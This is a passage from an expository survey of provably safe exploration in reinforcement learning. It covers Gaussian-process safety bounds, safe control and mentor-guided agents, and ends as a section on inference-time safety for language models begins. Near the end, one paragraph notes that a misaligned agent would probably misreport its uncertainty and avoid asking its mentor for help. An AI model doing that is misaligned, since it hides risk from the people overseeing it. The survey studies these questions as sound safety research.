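The noise term depends on the size of the measurement errors, the data collected so far and δ. B is an upper limit on the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions that the kernel defines. The norm, which depends on the kernel, roughly measures how much and how abruptly a function varies. The formula includes B because without a limit on the norm, f could drop sharply between two measurements.

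If all the error bars are correct, safety follows by induction.

1. Every input in the initial safe set is safe by assumption.
2. Suppose every input in the set is safe after t − 1 steps. If the agent adds x′ at step t, it does so because of some x in the set, and f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h. So x′ is safe too.

The agent is therefore safe at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure probability doesn't build up over time, because δ bounds the probability that any error bar is wrong during the whole run. But if the error bars are wrong, the agent may test unsafe inputs repeatedly. If the initial set contains an unsafe input, the agent can fail on its first step.

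### Learning dynamics in a single run

SafeOpt can test any input in its safe set directly. A robot that wants to measure its grip at the far end of a courtyard has to drive there first, and it must plan the drive with dynamics that it is still learning. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, prove a guarantee for this situation. Their system is

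x(k+1) = f\*(x(k), u(k)) + η(k)

where x is the state, u the control input, f\* the unknown dynamics and η the noise. The agent knows which states and inputs the constraints forbid, so it knows where the walls are but not how the wheels respond. It learns from one continuous run, and nobody ever resets it.

The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- **Regularity.** Each component of f\* has an RKHS norm below a known number. The noise never exceeds a known size.
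- **Lipschitz continuity.** The dynamics, the reward, the policies and the width of the error bars all change at a limited rate.
- **A safe set.** The agent starts in a region where a known policy can keep it forever, whatever the noise and whichever plausible dynamics are the true ones. Within that region, it can also steer from any state to any other in a limited time.
- **Diminishing information.** New measurements must eventually tell the agent less and less. Common kernels satisfy this condition on a bounded region.
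- **Familiarity with the safe set.** The agent already knows the dynamics inside the safe set to a small tolerance. Only the theorem about reward needs this assumption.

The agent keeps a set of all the dynamics that fit within its error bars. It accepts a plan only if, for all of these dynamics and every possible noise sequence, the system obeys the constraints and ends back in the safe set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics are among those the agent considers, in which case every accepted plan is safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, by contrast, only had to be able to return home with a chosen probability.

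From the acceptable plans, the agent chooses one that would reach a very uncertain state under at least one of the plausible dynamics. The true dynamics may take it somewhere else, but it still learns something. Suppose the model is accurate to within ε₁ everywhere along the route, and the noise is at most η̃. After h steps, the real route can then differ from the planned one by at most

(ε₁ + η̃) × (1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

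If the robot strays further than this, it must have passed through a place where the model's error exceeded ε₁, and it has just taken a measurement there. Otherwise, it ends up close to the uncertain state it was aiming for.

The sum in this bound can grow quickly. With no noise, ε₁ = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the routes may differ by up to 0.26 after 10 steps and up to 1.87 after 20. With L = 0.9, the difference never exceeds 0.1. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends exponentially on the planning horizon when L is above 1.

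The agent has nothing left to learn after a finite number of planning rounds, and the bound on that number grows at least in proportion to 1/ε₁², where ε₁ is the tolerance. To save time, the full algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as far as the task requires. It stops exploring when the highest reward possible under any plausible dynamics is within Kε of the reward it can guarantee under all of them, for some constant K. Until then, it replans whenever it has useful data, and it always keeps a safe way back without having to take it.

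With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays safe at all times, stops exploring within the time limit and ends with a policy π for which

J(π) ≥ J(benchmark) − Kε

where J is the expected reward over a fixed number of steps. The benchmark policy may start anywhere in the safe set. It must stay at least ε away from every limit, end back in the safe set, and connect to the policies already certified through an unbroken range of safe policies. The benchmark therefore leaves out the corner speeds above 3 metres per second. The designer can't make ε as small as they like either, since its minimum is proportional to the noise bound η̃. The safety promise has no end date, but the performance promise covers only the fixed planning horizon.

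Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs in the worst case. For n state dimensions and the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, this bound contains the factor (log 1/ε)^(n/2), while the upper bound for their own algorithm contains (log 1/ε)^(2n). They describe the bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but those factors can be large. With six dimensions and ε = 0.01, the factor is about 98 in the lower bound and about 91 million in the upper bound. The gap is larger still for the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions.

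### Two guarantees for learning in episodes

If the agent can restart after each episode, a designer can apply the SafeOpt rule to whole policies. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, do this with a limit d on the expected total cost of each episode. Their algorithm, ActSafe, may add a policy π to its safe set if the set already contains some π′ with

worst-case expected cost of π′ + distance(π, π′) ≤ d

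The worst case covers all plausible dynamics, and the distance limits how far the cost of π could exceed that of π′. In the first phase the agent ignores the reward and tries whichever safe policy would visit the most uncertain states. In the second phase it maximises the reward.

The distance formula is very cautious. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and Lipschitz constants of 1. Two policies that differ by 0.001 in every action then have a distance of about 100, which is the highest total cost an episode can have. With 5 units of budget to spare, the rule certifies only policies whose actions differ by about 0.00005 or less.

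ActSafe's final policy is within ε of the best policy reachable from the initial safe policies in H rounds of expansion, with a margin of ε. In the corner example, two rounds reach 1.9 metres per second. A robot with H = 2 could therefore meet the guarantee at 1.9, although 2.2 is also safe. A larger H raises the benchmark, but also the number of episodes the theorem requires. That number also grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so making episodes ten times as long multiplies this part of the bound by a million.

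*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts from a fallback policy instead of a set of policies. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the action and then following the fallback. If the total is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback chooses the action. If d is 5 and the cost so far is 2, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 2.7, but not one with 3.2.

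The agent plans by practising in a learned model of its environment. A practice run ends where the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can earn more another way. A bonus for actions with uncertain outcomes also makes it explore.

With probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps its expected cost within the limit in every episode. Its regret over N episodes grows no faster than Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much information the data can provide. This bound covers the reward earned during learning, whereas ActSafe may earn arbitrarily low reward in its first phase. The average regret per episode goes to zero if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), as it does for the squared exponential kernel.

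SOOPER's benchmark is the best policy that satisfies the true cost constraint, whether or not a chain of safe policies leads to it. In return, the theorem assumes that the fallback's expected future cost from every state is no higher than that of the best safe policy. Stopping might meet this condition in an empty corridor but not halfway across a busy road. The proof also requires the agent's uncertainty to shrink along the best policy's route. If the robot always turns back at the foot of the courtyard ramp, its uncertainty about the ramp can shrink only if the ramp resembles places it has already visited.

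| Algorithm | What stays safe | Resets | Benchmark for performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Every tested input | Not applicable | Best input it can reach safely |
| ActSafe | Average cost of each episode | Yes | Best policy within H rounds of expansion |
| SOOPER | Average discounted cost of each episode | Yes | Best policy that meets the cost limit |
| SageDynX | Every state and input | No | Best connected policy with a margin of ε |

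The noise assumptions partly explain the second column. ActSafe and SOOPER assume Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so a large enough disturbance can push the agent into an unsafe state from anywhere. SageDynX can protect every state because it assumes that no disturbance exceeds a known size. If its error bars are correct, the agent is safe under every sequence of disturbances up to that size, and the 1 − δ refers only to the probability that the data give correct error bars. A larger disturbance, such as a strong gust of wind, would void the guarantee.

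### Tests on simulated and real machines

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone with six state dimensions and a simulated racing car with four, using 10 random seeds for each. The drone had to follow a heart-shaped path inside a box while aerodynamic forces disturbed it, and the car had to follow a path without leaving the track. The researchers measured regret against a controller that knew the dynamics exactly. They compared SageDynX with a method that used only the initial data and another that explored first, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, before trying to follow the path. SageDynX had about a tenth of their regret on both tasks. Its regret rose at first as it gathered data, and then its behaviour came close to that of the fully informed controller. Calculating a sequence of control inputs for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop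 processor with a graphics card, fast enough for real-time use.

The theorem requires a plan to be safe under every plausible dynamics, but there are infinitely many, so no program can check them all. The implementation draws a finite number of dynamics from the Gaussian process and uses only simple policies. Prajapat and colleagues cite their earlier work to argue that this preserves the safety guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if the samples represent the true dynamics well enough.

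Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled racing car. They trained a fallback policy in simulation, then let the car learn to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car made 60 decisions per second, and delays in its controls and position measurements made the task harder. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the fallback. In another test, they trained the fallback on 25,000 recorded transitions from the real car, or about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it while meeting the limit.

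The limit allowed some collisions. Each time the car hit a tyre, its kinetic energy at that moment counted towards the limit, so a gentle touch used up less of it than a crash. The results therefore support a claim about average damage, which is also what the theorem guarantees.

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other algorithms on five tasks, including walking robots and a robot that steers around obstacles. They trained each fallback policy under slightly wrong dynamics, for instance with a different pole length or motor strength, then let the agents continue learning under the correct dynamics. They estimated costs from batches of 128 runs and used five seeds per task. SOOPER met the cost limit in every task throughout training, and no other algorithm that met the limit earned clearly more reward.

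In further tests, when the researchers halved the size of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15, agents that learned their main policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the earlier policy but used simple braking as its fallback stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. The researchers also added random noise of up to 0.25 to every action (on a scale from −1 to 1), and SOOPER still met the limit on all tasks.

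The program that Wendl and colleagues tested replaces the proof's Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty. It also learns the reward and the cost, which the main proof takes as given. The proof specifies how heavily the agent must penalise uncertainty when it estimates future costs. With γ = 0.99, four state dimensions, β = 2, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, this weight is about 5,900, so an uncertainty of 0.001 would add almost 6 to the estimated cost of each step. Wendl and colleagues compared several weights on a task in which a cart swings up a pole. Higher weights made the agent meet the limit more reliably but earn less reward.

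ActSafe's tests show a similar difference between a version close to the theory and a practical one. In the first tests, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes to control a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe incurred no safety costs, while a version that planned with the average model violated the constraint. ActSafe ended with a somewhat lower reward, which they attribute to its pessimism. For tasks with camera images they switched to neural networks, whose error bars aren't meaningful before training, so they gave every algorithm a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which violations didn't count. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the other algorithms, but it didn't avoid violations entirely. The theorem covers every episode from the first, so it doesn't apply to an agent that needs such a warm-up.

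### A norm that nobody can measure

Fiedler and colleagues object to a more basic assumption, that the designer knows B, the limit on the RKHS norm. The designer needs B to calculate β, but they argue that nobody knows how to derive it from realistic knowledge of a machine. An engineer who knows the robot's weight, tyres and top speed can't turn those facts into a value of B, even though mathematicians have many ways to characterise the norm. For some kernels, for example, it is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillations. The objection also applies to the theorems for ActSafe, SOOPER and SageDynX, which all assume a norm bound.

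Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of avoided the problem by setting β by rule of thumb, usually to 2, 3 or 4. They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the error bars contained the whole function. On average the error bars failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The number of failures varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

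An error bar can fail without causing SafeOpt to test an unsafe input, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function and counted the runs in which it tested an unsafe input. In the runs that used a formula for β, they set δ = 0.01, which allows violations in 1% of runs.

| How SafeOpt chose β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 of 10,000 |
| Formula with an assumed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 of 10,000 |
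| Formula with the true norm | 0 of 10,000 |

The last row supports the theorem, since the algorithm did better than promised with the right norm. With a norm four times too small, it failed in about 13% of runs, although its nominal guarantee was still 99%. The tests used an artificial function of one variable, so the percentages don't carry over to robots. They show that a wrong norm can lead to real violations, and the agent cannot detect the error in advance.

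Choosing a very large B may make the error bars so wide that the agent can't certify anything beyond its starting region, as in the corner example with β = 10. Fiedler and colleagues add that designers have no basis for judging which values are cautious. The kernel raises a related difficulty, because a function that has a finite norm under one setting of a kernel may not have one under another, and many programs adjust these settings as they run.

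### Replacing the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution is an algorithm called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It keeps the Gaussian process for deciding where to test next but doesn't use it for safety. If the agent measures y at input x, and no measurement error can exceed E, it may add x′ when

y − E − L × |x − x′| ≥ h

The proof is the same induction as before, with y − E as the lower bound. If the robot measures a clearance of 0.85 metres and E is 0.05, the lower bound is 0.8 and the certified radius is again 0.6. The guarantee is deterministic, so it has no δ. The designer can change β freely during a run, because a poor choice makes the search less efficient but can't make it unsafe.

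SafeOpt already needed L, so LoSBO's new requirement is a hard limit on measurement error. If a faulty sensor once overstates the clearance by 0.15 metres, a reading of 0.85 means a true clearance of 0.7, which justifies a radius of only 0.4. The robot would still try 1.6 metres per second, where the clearance could be 0.4 metres. LoSBO also gives up SafeOpt's performance guarantee, because the proof that SafeOpt finds the best reachable input doesn't carry over. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases. They saw no such cases in their experiments, where LoSBO often outperformed SafeOpt run with a correctly calculated β.

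They argue that engineers can judge L more easily than B because L limits how steeply the outcome can change with a machine's settings. This seems right for a robot's speed at a corner, but is less convincing where outcomes change abruptly. The robot's grip can drop within a centimetre at the edge of a puddle, and no moderate value of L allows for that. A designer can model a known boundary separately, but not an unexpected spill. Estimating L from data doesn't solve the problem either, since the agent would have to take the measurements before it knew which ones were safe.

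Other researchers have proposed heuristics for estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the available formulas generally yield lower bounds, whereas safety requires an upper bound. Suppose the robot's clearances at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres per second lie on a straight line. A gently sloping function fits these measurements, but so does one that drops to 0.2 metres at 1.15 metres per second. The measurements rule out norms too small to fit them, but not large ones. An estimate therefore has to assume that the function is about as smooth between the measurements as the measurements suggest.

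A designer can also assume directly that the model's error bars are correct. The proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER and SageDynX use the norm mainly to show that a Gaussian process has correct error bars, and Prajapat et al. note that any other model with a comparable error bound would work. For neural networks, As et al. and Wendl et al. both point to recalibration, which widens or narrows the error bars until they match the errors seen in data. This replaces the unknown norm with something a designer can test. But the test covers only states with data, and an agent that has explored cautiously has little data from the states where its error bars matter most.

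## Asking a mentor for help

A porter who has worked in the building for ten years may know how to take the courtyard ramp, which the robot has no data about. If the robot can ask the porter, it can learn which actions are safe without trying them. The porter doesn't need to know transition probabilities or estimate a Lipschitz constant, because the robot only has to see what the porter would do. In the Heaven or Hell problem, one answer from a porter who knows the doors is enough for the robot to choose the right one.

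### An advisor who stays out of traps

Kosoy calls this arrangement delegative reinforcement learning. At each step the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor. When it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent observes both the action and the new state. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities of an MDP with finitely many states and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state.

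Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane", where ε is a probability and not a loss of reward. In every state, the advisor

- never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, such as entering a trap
- takes an optimal action with a probability above ε.

A porter who wanders between safe corridors and takes the best route one time in ten is sane for ε = 0.05. Because a sane advisor never enters a trap, the agent can treat any action the advisor might take as safe. The algorithm uses this as follows:

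1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on its list. If the advisor would never take that action in that state under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

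Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the unmarked doors. Under the first, door 1 leads to the office and the porter always uses it. Under the second, the same is true of door 2. The robot draws the first hypothesis and plans to use door 1, but the porter would never use door 1 under the second, so the robot delegates to the porter. The porter walks through door 1, so the robot drops the second hypothesis.

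Delegating is also informative when the advisor is less predictable. Under the hypothesis the agent has drawn, the advisor takes the planned action with probability above ε, but under some other hypothesis the advisor never takes it. The agent can rule out the other hypothesis if the advisor takes the action, while the drawn hypothesis becomes less likely if the advisor repeatedly doesn't.

Kosoy measures time by the discount factor γ, which makes the agent look ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The regret grows no faster than this horizon raised to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows no faster than the horizon raised to the power 1/4. With γ = 0.9999, the horizon is 10,000 steps, and the bounds are 1,000 points of regret and 10 delegations, ignoring constants. Regret is measured against the best policy, so the agent can end up far better than its advisor. An agent that always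 delegated wouldn't meet the regret bound, because a sane advisor may choose at random among safe actions.

The constants are large, though. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound includes a factor of at least 75, which turns 1,000 points into 75,000. The robot could lose at most about 10,000 points over that horizon, so the bound gives no information. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the bound falls below 1% of the maximum reward only at a horizon of about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps.

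The agent can also enter a trap if misleading observations make it drop the true hypothesis, because it then checks its actions only against false ones. A lower threshold η makes this less likely, so the designer has to lower η as the horizon grows. If the real building was never among the hypotheses, the theorem doesn't apply.

### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed their agent, Mentee, for the same broad class of computable environments that their theorem about asymptotically optimal agents covers. It is an idealised Bayesian agent with beliefs about both the world and the mentor's policy. At each step, it calculates how much it expects to learn if the mentor takes over for the next few steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, so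 it never explores on its own.

Cohen and colleagues prove two results that hold with probability one. They assume that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers, and that there is a fixed limit on how far ahead Mentee effectively looks, as with a constant discount factor. As the history h grows longer,

- the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to 0
- any shortfall of Mentee's value V(Mentee, h) below the mentor's value V(mentor, h) also goes to 0.

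The first result holds because Mentee's initial beliefs have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If the probability of deferring kept returning to 0.01, for example, Mentee would keep gaining information without limit, which is impossible. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn. Its predictions for its own policy also become accurate, and it chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward, so it can't keep doing worse than the mentor.

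In the grid of traps described earlier, Cohen and colleagues gave Mentee a mentor that knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

However, the theorem compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from the same history. Like asymptotic optimality, it therefore does not count the loss from any trap Mentee has already entered. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee may still generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs.

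### Limiting the total chance of catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without Bayesian beliefs and bound the chance of catastrophe directly. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. Its chance of getting through the whole run is then

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent never observes μₜ, because we see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

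The robot can have a low average risk per step and still be unlikely to survive. Suppose it makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and each has a 1% chance of being fatal. The average risk is only 0.00001 per step, but the robot's chance of surviving all 1,000 mistakes is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as T grows. They also require the number of questions to be sublinear in T, so that the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero too.

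The first result shows that if an agent asks the mentor only a sublinear number of questions, its worst-case regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divides this interval into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges. Knowing which action is safe in one section gives no information about which is safe in any other.

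Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there and takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. If the risk can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, a wrong action has an average risk of 0.000025. The expected number of catastrophes would be about 11 if the run could continue after each one, and the agent's chance of avoiding all of them is roughly 0.00001.

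With fewer than 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about every one. With a million, each would be so narrow that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least about a 61% chance of surviving. The proof therefore uses a number between these two, which exists whenever the number of questions grows sublinearly.

Plaut and colleagues rule out this construction by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity by either the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension or the Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible learner.

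A porter who brakes whenever the slope exceeds some fixed angle has a policy from a class with VC dimension 1. The class has infinite Littlestone dimension because the opponent can always choose another slope between the steepest one where the porter didn't brake and the gentlest one where the porter did. For classes like this, the theorem also requires the inputs to be "smooth", which prevents an opponent from concentrating them too heavily on a few values.

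### Asking in unfamiliar states

With such a policy class, the agent can use a learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. It then searches its recorded answers for states in which the mentor took the predicted action. If the nearest is within distance ε of the current state, the agent follows the prediction. Otherwise it asks the mentor, takes the recommended action and records the answer.

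This rule protects the agent only if advice given in one state is nearly as good in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in state s. For any two states s and s′,

|μₜ(s, π(s)) − μₜ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

If the porter says to take a 10-degree ramp slowly and L is 0.001 per degree, the robot can follow the same advice on an 11-degree ramp at an added risk of at most 0.001. The agent only needs to measure the distance to the nearest recorded state; it doesn't need to know L.

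Local generalization compares two actions in the same situation, unlike the Lipschitz bounds that SafeOpt uses, which compare outcomes in two situations. At the edge of a puddle, a moderate Lipschitz bound fails, but local generalization still holds if the porter drives slowly on both sides.

The assumption fails if the state leaves out something important. Suppose the third-floor lift lobby has the office door on the left and the open shaft on the right, and the fourth-floor lobby has them the other way round. If the robot's state doesn't include the floor number, the distance between the two lobbies is zero, and no value of L can account for the difference between them. The robot then follows the third-floor advice on the fourth floor and rolls into the shaft.

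### From few mistakes to low regret

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues answered this a year later with a theorem for multichain MDPs, in which the agent may be unable to get from some states to others. The theorem allows infinitely many states. Their proof uses three reductions, each turning an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one.

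The numbers below are for a run of a million steps, where each state is described by a single number between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the policy class has Littlestone dimension 1. They leave out constants and logarithms.

1. **Learning from a sample of answers.** A learner that saw the mentor's action after every step would make at most one mistake. The agent asks at random on about 32,000 of the million steps and learns only from those. This multiplies the bound on its mistakes by 1,000,000/32,000, to about 32.
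2. **Making each mistake cheap.** The agent also asks whenever no suitable recorded state lies within ε = 0.001. By local generalization, each remaining mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so all 32 together add at most 0.032. The extra questions number only about 1,000 for each action, because the recorded states soon cover the whole range.
3. **Turning safety into reward.** The agent can lose reward by taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, or by ending up in worse states. The first loss is small because the mistakes are few and cheap. For the second, the chance that the agent's path has departed from the mentor's is at most about 0.032. A departure costs at most 1 point per step, so the expected loss is at most about 32,000 points.

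The third reduction doesn't change the algorithm. The agent never observes the risks, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the same run satisfies the safety bound for every definition of catastrophe that obeys local generalization. The proof uses a definition that measures how much the agent's transitions differ from the mentor's.

For states with n dimensions, the theorem bounds both the regret and the number of questions by a constant, and for regret also a logarithm, times

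T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Because the exponent is below 1, both bounds grow more slowly than T. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. The agent is compared with the mentor, who doesn't have to be optimal. Unlike Kosoy's agent and Mentee, this agent can't deliberately improve on the mentor's actions, because it learns to predict them and never uses the reward.

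### What a sublinear bound promises

The table shows this quantity for three values of n, again without constants and logarithms. Each figure applies to both the regret and the number of questions, and the percentages express it as a share of all steps.

| Dimensions of the state | Exponent | One million steps | One billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 (3.2%) | 5.6 million (0.56%) |
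| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 (18%) | 75 million (7.5%) |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 (53%) | 390 million (39%) |

With ten dimensions, the share falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. A sublinear bound means that the share eventually goes to zero, but not that it becomes small within the owner's lifetime. A regret of 530,000 in a million steps would allow the agent a 53% chance of entering Hell at the first step. The agent may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The exponent comes from the number of questions needed to cover an n-dimensional space, and they suggest that existing data could make many of those questions unnecessary.

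The chance of catastrophe also never reaches zero. In one dimension, the bound on the agent's excess risk is about 3.2% for a run of a million steps and 0.56% for a billion. If an owner runs 1,000 robots for a million steps each, a 3.2% risk means about 32 catastrophes. In the same setting, the earlier algorithm from 2024 reduces the bound to about 1%, but it asks about 100,000 questions.

The designer sets ε and the rate of random questions in advance, based on the planned length of the run. A robot that will run for a billion steps has stricter settings from the start than one that will run for a million, so the bound does not mean that a given robot becomes safer as its run goes on. In the basic algorithm, the rate of random questions stays constant throughout a run, although questions about unfamiliar states become rarer. If the length is unknown, the designer can restart the algorithm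 with new settings each time the run doubles in length.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One proposed version represents the policy class by a finite list of policies and updates a weight for each. For a million steps and a VC dimension of 5, the known upper bound on the list's length is about 10³⁸.

### Whether the mentor can do the job

All these regret bounds take the mentor's mistakes as given. If the porter has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, an agent with an excess risk of 3 percentage points may have a total risk of 8%. Plaut and colleagues (2024) argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

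Human mentors may find that standard hard to meet when they have to answer thousands of questions. If a porter gives a fatal answer once in every 100,000 questions, the chance of at least one fatal answer in 32,000 questions is about 27%. The theorem also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy and always gives the same answer in the same state. A porter who answers differently when tired violates this assumption.

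The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. If the robot makes one decision per second, a million steps take less than 12 days. The porter then gets a question every 32 seconds on average in one dimension, and every two seconds in ten dimensions, day and night. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut recognises that human responses may be too slow and supervisors too few. Plaut proposes that the agent act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing or following a fallback policy. This requires a safe way to wait, so a robot already sliding down a ramp can't rely on it.

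Even a prompt and careful mentor may misjudge the situation. The theorem assumes that the state contains everything relevant, but a porter advising by telephone may not see that the floor is wet. Cohen and colleagues also note that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because they would never think of them, so a mentor might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one. This is why Mentee lets the mentor act instead of asking the mentor to approve the agent's plans. Where a mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise, Cohen and colleagues consider it better to let the mentor block them.

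The agent has to know when to ask for help. The theorem assumes the agent can measure the exact distance between states, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector is still an open problem. Plaut describes tests in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall.

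Plaut and collaborators then allowed the agent to hand over to a mentor for the rest of a level, and compared several ways of deciding when to do so. Some established detection methods did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability and asking with the same fixed probability at every step. Plaut explains that the second method worked because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin, and running to the wall does no harm in this game. A robot heading for a lift shaft could fall in before it asked for help. Plaut suggests that the detection methods failed because moving a small coin is a subtler change than those they are usually tested on. They could miss a puddle on a familiar floor for the same reason.

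An agent could also recognise its uncertainty and still not ask for help. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its designer's, would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut therefore proposes using requests for help during training, with an agent that is uncertain about its objective and so has a reason to ask. The proposal isn't meant to catch a deceptive agent after deployment.

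### Abstaining when nobody can help

In Liaw and Plaut's bandit with an "abstain" option, described earlier, the agent has no mentor. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent has to learn from its own commitments, so it must accept some losses.

Caution is necessary from the first round. Liaw and Plaut show that if the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, which can happen when extreme inputs are common enough, some reward function gives infinite expected regret to any agent that always commits in the first round.

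The algorithm has the agent always abstain outside a trusted region, whose radius is ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. It divides this region into small cubes. The agent commits in a cube until its data show that committing is harmful throughout the cube, then abstains there permanently. For a million rounds, the radius is about 14. If L = 1, the agent can lose at most about 14 points by committing on an input at that distance, since the reward at the origin is positive. It may take such a loss several times before it starts abstaining in a cube.

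Apart from constants, the regret is at most

T^((n + 1)/(n + 2)) × (ln T)^(n + 1) + T × P(an input lies outside the region)

The second term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. If one input in 14 lies outside the region, the loss can reach about 71,000 points in a million rounds. The first term again gives a weak bound for runs of realistic length. In one dimension, it is about 10,000 × 191, or 1.9 million points.

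This guarantee limits the size of losses but doesn't rule out harm. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every sense, because any finite loss becomes small compared with T if the run is long enough, whereas the loss from a trap in an MDP grows with T. The model also assumes that abstaining is always safe and doesn't affect the next input. That may be true of a program that declines to classify an X-ray, but not of a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation.

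## Language model outputs described as almost surely safe

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike a surgical robot, it can stop halfway and start again without hurting anyone, as long as nobody has read the text. A program can therefore generate hundreds of possible answers, score each one for harm and show the user only the best. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat this search as a problem in safe reinforcement learning. Their method, InferenceGuard, selects among a model's outputs without retraining the model, and they claim that it produces safe responses "almost surely". A journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026).

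### Each token as an action

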